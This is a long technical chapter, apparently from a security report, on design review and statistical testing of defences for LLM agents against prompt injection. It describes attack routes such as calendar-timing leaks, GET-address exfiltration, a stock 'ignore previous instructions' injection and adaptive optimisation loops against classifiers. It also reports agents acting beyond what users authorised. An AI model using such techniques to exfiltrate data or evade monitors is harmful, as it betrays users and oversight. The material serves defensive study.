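Tools that look acceptable separately can be insecure together, so OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends testing combinations. It gives the example of an agent that can run system commands through a shell on a machine with unrestricted network access. The agent can use the shell to bypass any controls in its official web tool. A diagram that shows only the official tool would therefore miss the shell's access to the network.

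In a large system, the reviewer can start with the paths that could do the most damage. The same guide defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. If an agent drafts customer emails, requiring a person's approval may limit what it sends, but the agent has already read sensitive records, which could still leave the system by another route.

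### Checking each rule

Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate that makes the necessary checks explicit. The model proposes an action from a finite list, with parameters of specified types. Ordinary code then allows or denies the action, using facts such as the user's identity and the data's labels, and a trusted adapter carries out permitted actions. They prove that no model output can cause a denied action if the deciding code is correct and deterministic, does not use an LLM, and checks every action. This follows almost immediately from the conditions, so the theorem is most useful as a checklist.

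To check coverage, the reviewer looks for other ways to achieve what the rule forbids. For instance, a restriction on a file-reading tool must also cover system commands that can read the same files. Bhattarai and Vu likewise limit their claim to tools that pass through the gate and channels that carry labels.

To check that a rule is independent of the model, the reviewer asks whether anything the model writes could change the rule or its inputs. An agent that can edit its own settings file may be able to switch a rule off. A rule that blocks every document marked "confidential" depends on a model's judgement if a classifier assigns the marks, even though the blocking code is deterministic. The reviewer should record that path as protected by a filter. A prompt instruction never to share secrets is not a fixed rule either.

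A design review should also examine when a system checks permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component, and the agent continues to use its stored permissions for sensitive account functions. A check before each action could use current permissions instead.

The reviewer checks whether each rule is on by default for new users, who can change that setting, and what happens if the software that checks requests against the rule fails. If that software allows every request when it cannot reach its policy server, an attacker may only need to cause an outage to get around the rule.

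### What the rules still permit

For each allow-list entry, the reviewer asks who owns the destination now, who can read data there and whether it forwards requests. The reviewer also checks any limits on the type of request. OpenAI's programming agent Codex, for example, has settings for permitted domains and HTTP methods, which are types of web request such as GET for fetching a page and POST for submitting data. Allowing only GET does not stop data from being sent out, because a GET request can carry data in its address.

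Where the rules leave a choice, the reviewer calculates its residual capacity. Suppose an assistant may add half-hour events to a calendar, and outsiders can see when the owner is busy but not the events' titles. An empty 40-hour week has 80 slots, so one event can reveal $\log_2 80 \approx 6.3$ bits. The number of patterns that four events can make is

$$\binom{80}{4} = 1{,}581{,}580.$$

That is more than the million possible six-digit codes, so an injection could leak a login code through a calendar that hides all its text. As with page fetches, the limit has to apply to all events together.

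The diagram should mark human approval separately, because code can force the agent to wait for approval, but the decision then depends on a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an email is harder through a voice interface than on a desktop screen. Even a careful user may miss data encoded in non-printing characters. An attacker can also avoid the approval step. If a programming agent needs permission to download a package, the attacker can have it add a malicious package to the code instead and wait for the developer to install it.

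The approval screen should show the exact call, including the recipient and full contents, with hidden characters made visible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval. If the agent decides, an injection may make it treat an action as routine.

A design review should record who can write stored data and who will read it later. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group's agent that saves one scientist's preferred methods in shared notes. When a colleague asks about the group's work, the agent reveals the scientist's unpublished plans. The leak doesn't require prompt injection, so blocking untrusted input would not prevent it. The notes also need confidentiality labels.

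Finally, the reviewer writes down what will trigger another review. OpenAI's enterprise guide lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments as triggers. It also warns that an update can give a read-only connector write access, and recommends disabling such additions until someone has reviewed them. Other changes, such as a lapsed domain or a new preview feature in a chat application, may happen without notice, so the allow-list and the list of display programs need scheduled checks too.

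### When inspection is enough

A reviewer can establish a no-flow claim by inspection if they can enumerate the relevant channels, ordinary code does the blocking, and the implementation matches the design. These conditions may hold for only some channels. For example, an assistant may have a sound rule for web requests but still rely on the user's approval for emails.

Checking the last condition usually requires access to the code and configuration. Testers can also replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action directly, so they don't need clever prompt injections. If any forbidden request gets through, the claim is false. If none does, the test supports the claim but doesn't prove that the code has no other exceptions.

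When a path depends on a filter, assessing its security requires statistical testing. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone cannot give a model an unforgeable way to separate commands from data when both arrive in the same stream of text. Their theorem is only that some attack will succeed with non-zero probability. This is a weak result, because a model that samples its output may assign some probability to almost any reply. It rules out a guarantee, but the failure rate could still be one in ten or one in a trillion.

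### Six designs that shorten the review

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present six patterns for agents that handle untrusted text. Each removes arrows from the diagram, so the reviewer has fewer paths to check:

| Pattern | How it works | Path it removes | Path it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The LLM turns a request into predefined actions and never sees their results | From tool results to the LLM | From the user's text, including anything pasted, to the choice of action |
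| Plan-then-execute | The LLM fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | From outside data to the choice of calls | From outside data to the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate LLM call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | From one document to the processing of another | From each document to its own answer |
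| Dual LLM | A planner uses tools, while a quarantined LLM without tools reads outside data and returns variables | From outside data to the planner | From outside data to the variables, which a tool may send |
| Code-then-execute | The LLM writes a program before the system runs it on outside data | From outside data to the program's instructions | From outside data to the program's values and branches |
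| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the LLM writes its final reply | Directly from the prompt to the reply | From the prompt through any intermediate result that remains |

The remaining paths can still be dangerous. For example, an assistant might commit to using only the commands `find` and `mv` to tidy a folder. Neither command is obviously harmful, but an injected instruction could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The reviewer therefore has to check which arguments the commands may receive.

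Map-reduce limits the damage more. Suppose a separate LLM call checks whether each file is an invoice, and a later step emails the invoices to the accounting department. Malicious text in a file can change the answer for that file to "yes", but it cannot affect the answer for any other file. The attacker gains little, since a fake invoice would have achieved the same result.

The security of context-minimisation depends on how much information remains after the deletion. In one case study, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, asks a doctor for a diagnosis and then explains it. If the developer deletes only the patient's prompt, injected instructions could still reach the model through the summary. The developer can delete the summary too, which makes the answer less personal, or restrict it to fields with no free text.

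Restricted formats are safe only if they are narrow enough. For programming agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe and gives the 29-character example `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which alludes to a command that deletes files. A list of permitted names would stop this attack, but it would also keep the agent from learning about new functions.

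The patterns work by preventing agents from performing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this restriction because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend combining patterns because each one leaves some attacks possible.

### The Rule of Two

Before drawing any paths, a reviewer can quickly check a design against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta's example is an email agent with access to untrusted messages, private data and a tool for sending mail. The developer can remove any one of the three by accepting messages only from trustworthy senders, running the agent without private data, or restricting sending to trusted recipients or drafts that a person has checked. An agent that needs all three in one session should not act without supervision.

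A design review should examine whether each restriction fully removes the property that the developer counts as removed. For example, checking a message's sender does not establish who wrote the text, because a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message. Similarly, Meta's travel assistant limits web requests to addresses from trusted sources, but it may still reveal data through its choice of address.

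Meta's Rule of Two is better understood as a way to reduce the most serious consequences than as proof that a design is safe. Meta's diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That label is too strong, because an agent without private data can still send spam or make harmful changes if it reads untrusted input and acts on it. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover every threat, that a compliant design may fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that developers still need other protections.

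It also applies within a session, although Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through. For example, the agent may browse the internet first and then read internal data after permanently losing the ability to communicate. This order protects the internal data, but any private data already in the prompt could leak while the agent browses. Dongol's fence theorem explains why the agent would have to lose the ability to communicate earlier to protect that data too.

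### Official advice in the UK

In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for the attacker. David C argues that developers should constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the LLM, and reconsider using an LLM if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

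One rule, reported from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when an LLM reads information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email would therefore lose any access that the stranger does not have. This rule is a good starting point for a review, but it would prevent a single model from comparing the email with the user's private calendar. The Record reports on a proposal whose creator acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Separate model calls and labels can recover some of the lost capabilities.

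The joint guidance that the NCSC helped write in May 2026 recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This avoids many of the worst outcomes, but taken literally it rules out most email assistants. The guidance also recommends prompt-injection filters, secondary agents and fixed restrictions, among many other measures. A developer could adopt many of these measures and still leave an open path, so a review still needs the diagram.

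The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 recommends denying network connections by default where possible and using allow-lists or proxies for the exceptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model. According to DIGIT, the additional safeguards may include classifiers and "deterministic provers". A reviewer needs to distinguish between these, because only the provers could support a no-flow claim. The NCSC plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

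### An assistant with mail, calendar and search

A hypothetical assistant can read and send email, read and add calendar events, search the web, open the results and display images. It also keeps notes from one chat to the next. One model performs all these tasks. The developer has added a classifier that scans incoming emails for hidden instructions.

Untrusted input can enter through emails, calendar invitations, web content and saved notes. Data can leave through sent emails, calendar events, search queries, page requests and image requests. Since the single model connects every entry point to every exit channel, the diagram has $4 \times 5 = 20$ paths. The classifier protects the five that start with an email and leaves the other fifteen unprotected.

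The developer redesigns the assistant using the dual LLM pattern. A planner receives only the user's typed request and saved notes, which are now restricted to text the user typed. The planner chooses all the tool calls before a second model, the reader, opens any outside text. The reader has no tools or network access. If a tool fails, the assistant stops and shows a fixed message, so an error cannot bring outside text to the planner.

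| Channel | Before | After | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Filter for emails; otherwise open | Fixed rule: the planner writes every query before the reader opens anything | Words from the user's request and notes |
| Page requests | Filter for emails; otherwise open | Absent: the assistant reads excerpts already held by the search provider | Nothing |
| Image requests | Filter for emails; otherwise open | Fixed rule: replies are plain text, and the app shows only images from its own storage | An address that the user copies out by hand |
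| Calendar events | Filter for emails; otherwise open | Fixed rule: events have no guests or visible titles, and the reader choosing a time sees only one email and the user's busy times | A choice of time based on that email and those busy times |
| Sent emails | Filter for emails; otherwise open | Fixed rule: the user types the recipient; human approval for the exact text | Private data in a message that the user approves by mistake |

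The reviewer can now make no-flow claims for search queries, page requests and image requests, if the implementation matches the table and the user did not paste a stranger's text into the request. The app should convert stored images to a simple format first, because some image files can load web addresses themselves.

Calendar events need a different claim because a stranger's email can influence the time of an event, which violates integrity. But the reader that chooses the time never receives the login code or other private messages, so it cannot encode them in its choice. Outsiders who can see the calendar already know its busy times. For emails, the fixed rule protects the choice of recipient, but the safety of the contents depends on how carefully the user reads them.

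The redesigned assistant is less convenient. It cannot open a full web page, invite guests to a meeting, or look up a restaurant named in a friend's email unless the user types the name. An injected instruction can still make the reader's summary false.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The announcement says that the mode "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use for exfiltration. It leaves entry points such as cached web content and uploaded files open. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the product's help page, gives enough detail to compare the main routes:

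| Feature | Effect of Lockdown Mode | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses cached content only | Fixed rule |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve images from the web | Fixed rule, if every app that displays replies applies it |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Turns them off | Absent |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Prevents users from approving network access | Fixed rule |
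| File downloads for data analysis | Turns them off, but still permits manual uploads | Absent |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | Blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections | Fixed rule whose exact coverage needs checking |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Leaves the choice of apps and actions to administrators | Depends on each workspace |
| Memory and conversation sharing | Makes no change | Separate review needed |
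| Codex | Does not affect network access | Not protected by Lockdown Mode |

The browsing rule is strong, but a reviewer should check whether requesting a missing page can cause OpenAI's crawler to fetch it later. If so, an attacker could still receive data in the page's address after a delay.

Managed workspaces take the most work to review. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling any action in an untrusted app, or write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. It considers read actions in trusted apps less risky as ways to send data out, but notes that they can supply private data for an attacker to steal through another channel. OpenAI is right to focus on who can observe each action's effects. That depends on the organisation, so a reviewer cannot tell from the name "Lockdown Mode" which paths for stealing data remain.

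Users of personal and self-serve business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. If a protected chat saves an injected instruction to memory, the model might follow it in a later chat with Lockdown Mode off, unless another safeguard blocks it. A reviewer would need to check whether memories saved in protected chats can reach unprotected ones. In managed workspaces, the restrictions of a Lockdown Mode role override permissions from a user's other roles, which is safer.

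Codex has its own network settings, so an organisation that enables Lockdown Mode for its staff has to review those separately. Lockdown Mode could stop a programmer from browsing live pages in ChatGPT while Codex, with network access enabled, still sends requests to outside servers.

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". The remaining risks it lists are enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques. The cached-browsing rule may still justify the claim that no data leaves through live web requests made through browsing, but someone with access to OpenAI's implementation would have to confirm this. Outsiders can review the documented design and test the product for exceptions.

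## Testing filters on fixed sets of attacks

When a design review finds that only a filter blocks an attack path, the developer has to measure how often attacks succeed and how often the filter blocks harmless use. Developers usually do this by running a fixed set of attacks and a set of harmless tasks.

### Attack success and false alarms

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions, and the password-reset link reaches the tester's server six times. The attack success rate is 6/200, or 3%. This rate depends partly on what the tester counts as a success.

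A simple way to test for leaks is to plant a unique marker in the private data and search the agent's output for it. Alpay and Alpay (2026) do this in *AgentSecBench* and pair each attack with a harmless input, so they can subtract the cases where the marker would have appeared anyway. If the marker appears, the data has leaked. But they point out that a missing marker does not prove the data stayed private, because the model may have paraphrased the secret. The search would also miss the reset link if the assistant sent it backwards.

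False alarms need a separate test set, and the two rates should be read together, because a filter can stop every attack simply by blocking everything. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters for programming agents on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin", with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. One filter, Qwen3Guard, raised no false alarms on the twins, but only because it blocked nothing in either set. Another, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of each, so it was no more likely to block a dangerous tool than a safe one.

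Wu and colleagues also built their own filter. When it could read only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it could also see what each command had done in an isolated trial run, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The added information improved both rates, whereas making a filter stricter usually improves one and worsens the other.

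Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an early test of the filter that decides which of Claude Code's actions may run. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged ones:

| Version of the filter | Blocked, of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Missed, of 52 real actions that went too far | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
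|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic counts the blocks in the first column as false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the full filter would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. This is workable in Claude Code because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task.

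The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

Both rates can change greatly with the test set. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on requests whose scope was deliberately unclear. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, 81.0% got through. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's figures, since the workloads were so different. Part of the difference arose because more than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. A design review could have found this exemption without running any attacks.

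### AgentDojo

Many studies of prompt injection use the AgentDojo benchmark, including studies of several systems described above. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat application Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools for an agent to use and data for the tools to act on. A test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker plants text in the data to make the agent email a security code to the attacker.

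After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over an LLM judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
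- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing them within each environment gave 629 test cases:

$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629.$$

By June 2026 the number of combinations had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

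An attack success rate is hard to interpret alone. In these results, Command R+ had a rate below 1%, but it completed only about a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack. A model that weak often fails at the attacker's task too. Averages also hide large differences between cases. With GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, but attacks never achieved one travel goal, because it required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal data.

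The wording of the injection mattered even more. On GPT-4o, an injection that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 5.4% of cases, while one that posed as an important message from the user succeeded in 57.7%. A tester who tried only the first would have underestimated the attack success rate about tenfold.

Debenedetti and colleagues also added a classifier that scanned each tool's output and stopped the agent if it detected an injection. Attack success fell to about 8%, but they judged that the classifier raised too many false alarms. Utility under attack dropped from 50% to 21%. Some of that drop came from correct detections, because stopping the agent abandons the user's task. Benign utility, which is measured without attacks, is therefore a better measure of false alarms.

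A filter's measured benign utility depends on what the harmless test data contains. If the test emails include few legitimate instructions, a filter that blocks every instruction will seem more useful than it would be in an office. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties.

The AgentDojo documentation lists judging a defence with only the default attacks as an unsuitable use of the benchmark. A developer can easily build a filter that recognises those messages, so a convincing evaluation also needs attacks designed against the filter.

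### What a clean result shows

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

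The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. (This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.)

| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Tries an attacker needs for even odds at that rate |
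|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 72 | 4.1% | 17 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 690 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |

The last column solves $(1-p)^k = 0.5$ for $k$, the number of tries that gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting through at least once. When $p$ is at the bound, $k$ is always about 23% of the number of tries the tester made.

To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

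The same formula applies to false alarms. *CodeIPI*, a test of injections against programming agents, has 35 attack samples and 10 harmless ones, and reports no false alarms for any model in any run. With so few harmless samples, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Running the same ten again would hardly reduce the uncertainty, which is about harmless requests outside the set.

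Repeated attacks can add little information about a filter. The 629 cases in AgentDojo share 27 attacker goals, so a filter that recognises one goal may stop the attacks in dozens of cases. Some studies also set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token at each step. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did this for 13 models on AgentDojo. At that setting, running the same attack again usually gives the same result, so the second run adds almost no information.

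### An older result about reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

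Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that fixing faults as they appear removes the ones that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, blocking each newly discovered attack can improve a filter quickly at first but still leave many rare weaknesses.

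Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period without failures says about the future. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system runs for time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand failure-free hours. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508-7, also recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

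Despite this limit, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves describe a favourable case, in which a system rarely receives an input but testers can run it very quickly. If the system handles one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 114 years of testing fall to 16 days, even with a single copy.

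Testing filters seems to be this favourable case, because attempts are cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost about $1,700, which any large developer could afford.

Littlewood and Strigini's predictions hold only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive, which is the harder requirement to meet. An aircraft's next thousand flights will probably be much like its last thousand, but attackers choose their inputs to cause a failure and can change them after the test. Testing a filter on thirty thousand variations of last year's attacks would give a low bound on its failure rate for those attacks, but not for new ones.

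### The August 2026 evaluation of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a good example because Anthropic published unusually detailed results and many people rely on it. It is now the default mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode has two layers. One scans the web pages, files and other tool outputs that the agent reads, and adds a warning if it detects an injection. The other, the two-stage classifier, judges the agent's proposed actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, so an attacker's text in those outputs cannot reach it directly.

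Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the Trajectory Labs test mentioned at the start, in which no injection succeeded. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, for 720 attempts per model. A successful injection would have caused serious harm in real use, such as exfiltration or financial fraud.

If all 720 runs count as independent, the upper bound for each model is 0.42%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 167 independent tries. But the ten runs of each scenario share the same injected text and task. If only the scenarios are independent, the sample size is 72 and the bound is 4.1%, which gives an attacker a 50% chance after 17 tries. The appropriate bound is probably between these two. A standard approximation for repeated measurements divides the 720 runs by $1+9\rho$,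 where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the correlation is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%.

These bounds cover only attacks like those in the sample. Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to the held-out scenarios, but the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. The result shows that those attacks did not carry over to the newer models, but it does not show how well attacks optimised against the newer models would work.

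When the same models ran without auto mode, with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, or about two of the 2,160 attempts across the three models. If the runs were independent, a filter that did nothing would therefore have had about a 51% chance of no successful attacks in 720 attempts, and a 13% chance across all 2,160. The models' own resistance to injection provided nearly all the protection in this test, so the clean result with auto mode on is only weak evidence that the filter works.

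The attacks were not simply feeble. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex programming agent, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. This is better evidence about a filter, because there were enough successes without it for the reduction to be visible. (OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figures may no longer apply.)

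#### Testing the classifier directly

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions so that the classifier could be tested on actions the model itself might never propose. After Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

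On the unseen set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. The 7% combines unseen attacks with attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so it probably makes the classifier look slightly better than it is.

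A miss rate of 7% is compatible with no successes in 720, because an injection first has to persuade the model to propose a harmful action and then has to get that action past the classifier:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model proposes the action}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it, given that it was proposed}).$$

The Trajectory Labs test measures the whole product, and Apollo's test concerns the second factor. But multiplying 0.09% by 7% would not give a reliable estimate, because the injections that persuade a capable model may be the ones that make a harmful action look like part of the user's task. Those actions are also the hardest for the classifier to recognise.

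Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) adds that the developer of such a filter must decide when it should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to prevent the damage.

#### Comparing the filter with people

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human reviewers, mentioned at the start, used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers became less careful as the session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

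The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the testers were not working on their own projects and risked less than a developer whose passwords are on the machine. The study also used openly dangerous commands, so the 89% does not apply to injections that disguise an action as routine.

Records of real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do different work.

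Later in August, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Johann Rehberger had defeated auto mode in 60–80% of attempts in small trials. He said Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature, not a security guarantee.

### Whether a low rate is good enough

The calculation of 167 tries supports Willison's view that a filter with a high detection rate can still be inadequate for security. But it understates the danger by treating each try as independent, with the same chance of success. A success rate of 0.4% could also mean that one attack in 250 works every time, and an attacker who finds that attack can use it on everyone.

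Attackers can also reach many people's agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.42% chance of obeying it, about 42 will obey. If the chance were one in 10,000, the attacker could still expect one agent to obey.

One argument for accepting a filter that misses some dangerous commands is that relying on users is worse. Anthropic's data show that users approve 97% of permission requests, and many have switched off some of the checks. A filter that catches most dangerous commands is a large improvement on that. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that where human surgeons often fail, even a moderately dependable surgical robot may reduce the risk. The analogy is imperfect because attacks on a filter, unlike a patient's anatomy, can be designed to exploit its weaknesses.

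The comparison also depends on whose review the filter replaces. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic conceded that a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Willison agrees with Anthropic that auto mode is better than asking tired reviewers to approve action after action. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He and Anthropic differ over how much an agent should be able to access when a filter is its main protection.

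Another argument for filters is that a developer can use several. Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers compound, since an injection has to get past the scanner and then produce an action that the classifier accepts. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. But Littlewood and Strigini found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so redundancy helps less than independence would imply. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that using several versions brings some improvement over using one.

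Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and both filters always catch them, while each filter misses half of the remaining 10%. Each still has an average miss rate of 5%. Even if the two fail independently on the hard attacks, both miss

$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%$$

of all attacks, ten times the first estimate. An attacker who has learned which attacks are hard will send only those, and a quarter of them will get through.

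The study with paid testers contains a small example of this dependence. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if people and the filter had failed independently. Requiring both the filter and a person to approve each command would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

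A miss rate also matters more when one successful attack can do more damage. A rate of 0.4% may be acceptable if an injection can at worst spoil a file that the developer can restore, but it is hard to defend if a single success exposes a company's passwords.

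## Adaptive attacks and red-teaming

A fixed test set contains attacks written before any of them were tried on the filter. A real attacker can try a message, see the result, reword it and try again, and needs only one version that works. The average success rate on a fixed set, however large, therefore doesn't measure how likely such an attacker is to eventually get past the filter.

Let $s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ gets past a defence. A fixed test estimates the average of $s$ over some collection of attacks. An attacker who can afford an amount of effort $B$ gets the maximum instead:

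$$W(B) = \max_{a \in R(B)} s(a),$$

where $R(B)$ is the set of attacks that this much effort can turn up. Suppose 3 of 10,000 rewordings of a malicious email always get past the email assistant's classifier and the rest never do. The average is 0.03%, and someone trying rewordings at random would need about 3,300 attempts. But if the attacker can see the classifier's score for each version, they can keep the changes that lower it and may need only a few dozen. After that, the attack works every time.

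Adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a specific defence, search for that maximum. Developers usually run them as part of red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Four forms of one attack loop

Most adaptive attacks on LLMs follow the same loop, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates the way of proposing new ones. The loop has four common forms:

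| Form | How it produces new candidates | How Nasr and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates which changes of token would most help the attack, which requires access to the model's internals | Against one defence |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker LLM writes candidates, and training rewards it for the ones that score well | 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample |
| Search | An LLM rewrites the best texts found so far, and another LLM grades the results from 1 to 10 | Up to 800 queries for each scenario |
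| Human | People write and refine texts themselves | A contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

Gradient-based attacks worked very well in older research on fooling image classifiers. They are less reliable on text because swapping a single word can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend the other three methods.

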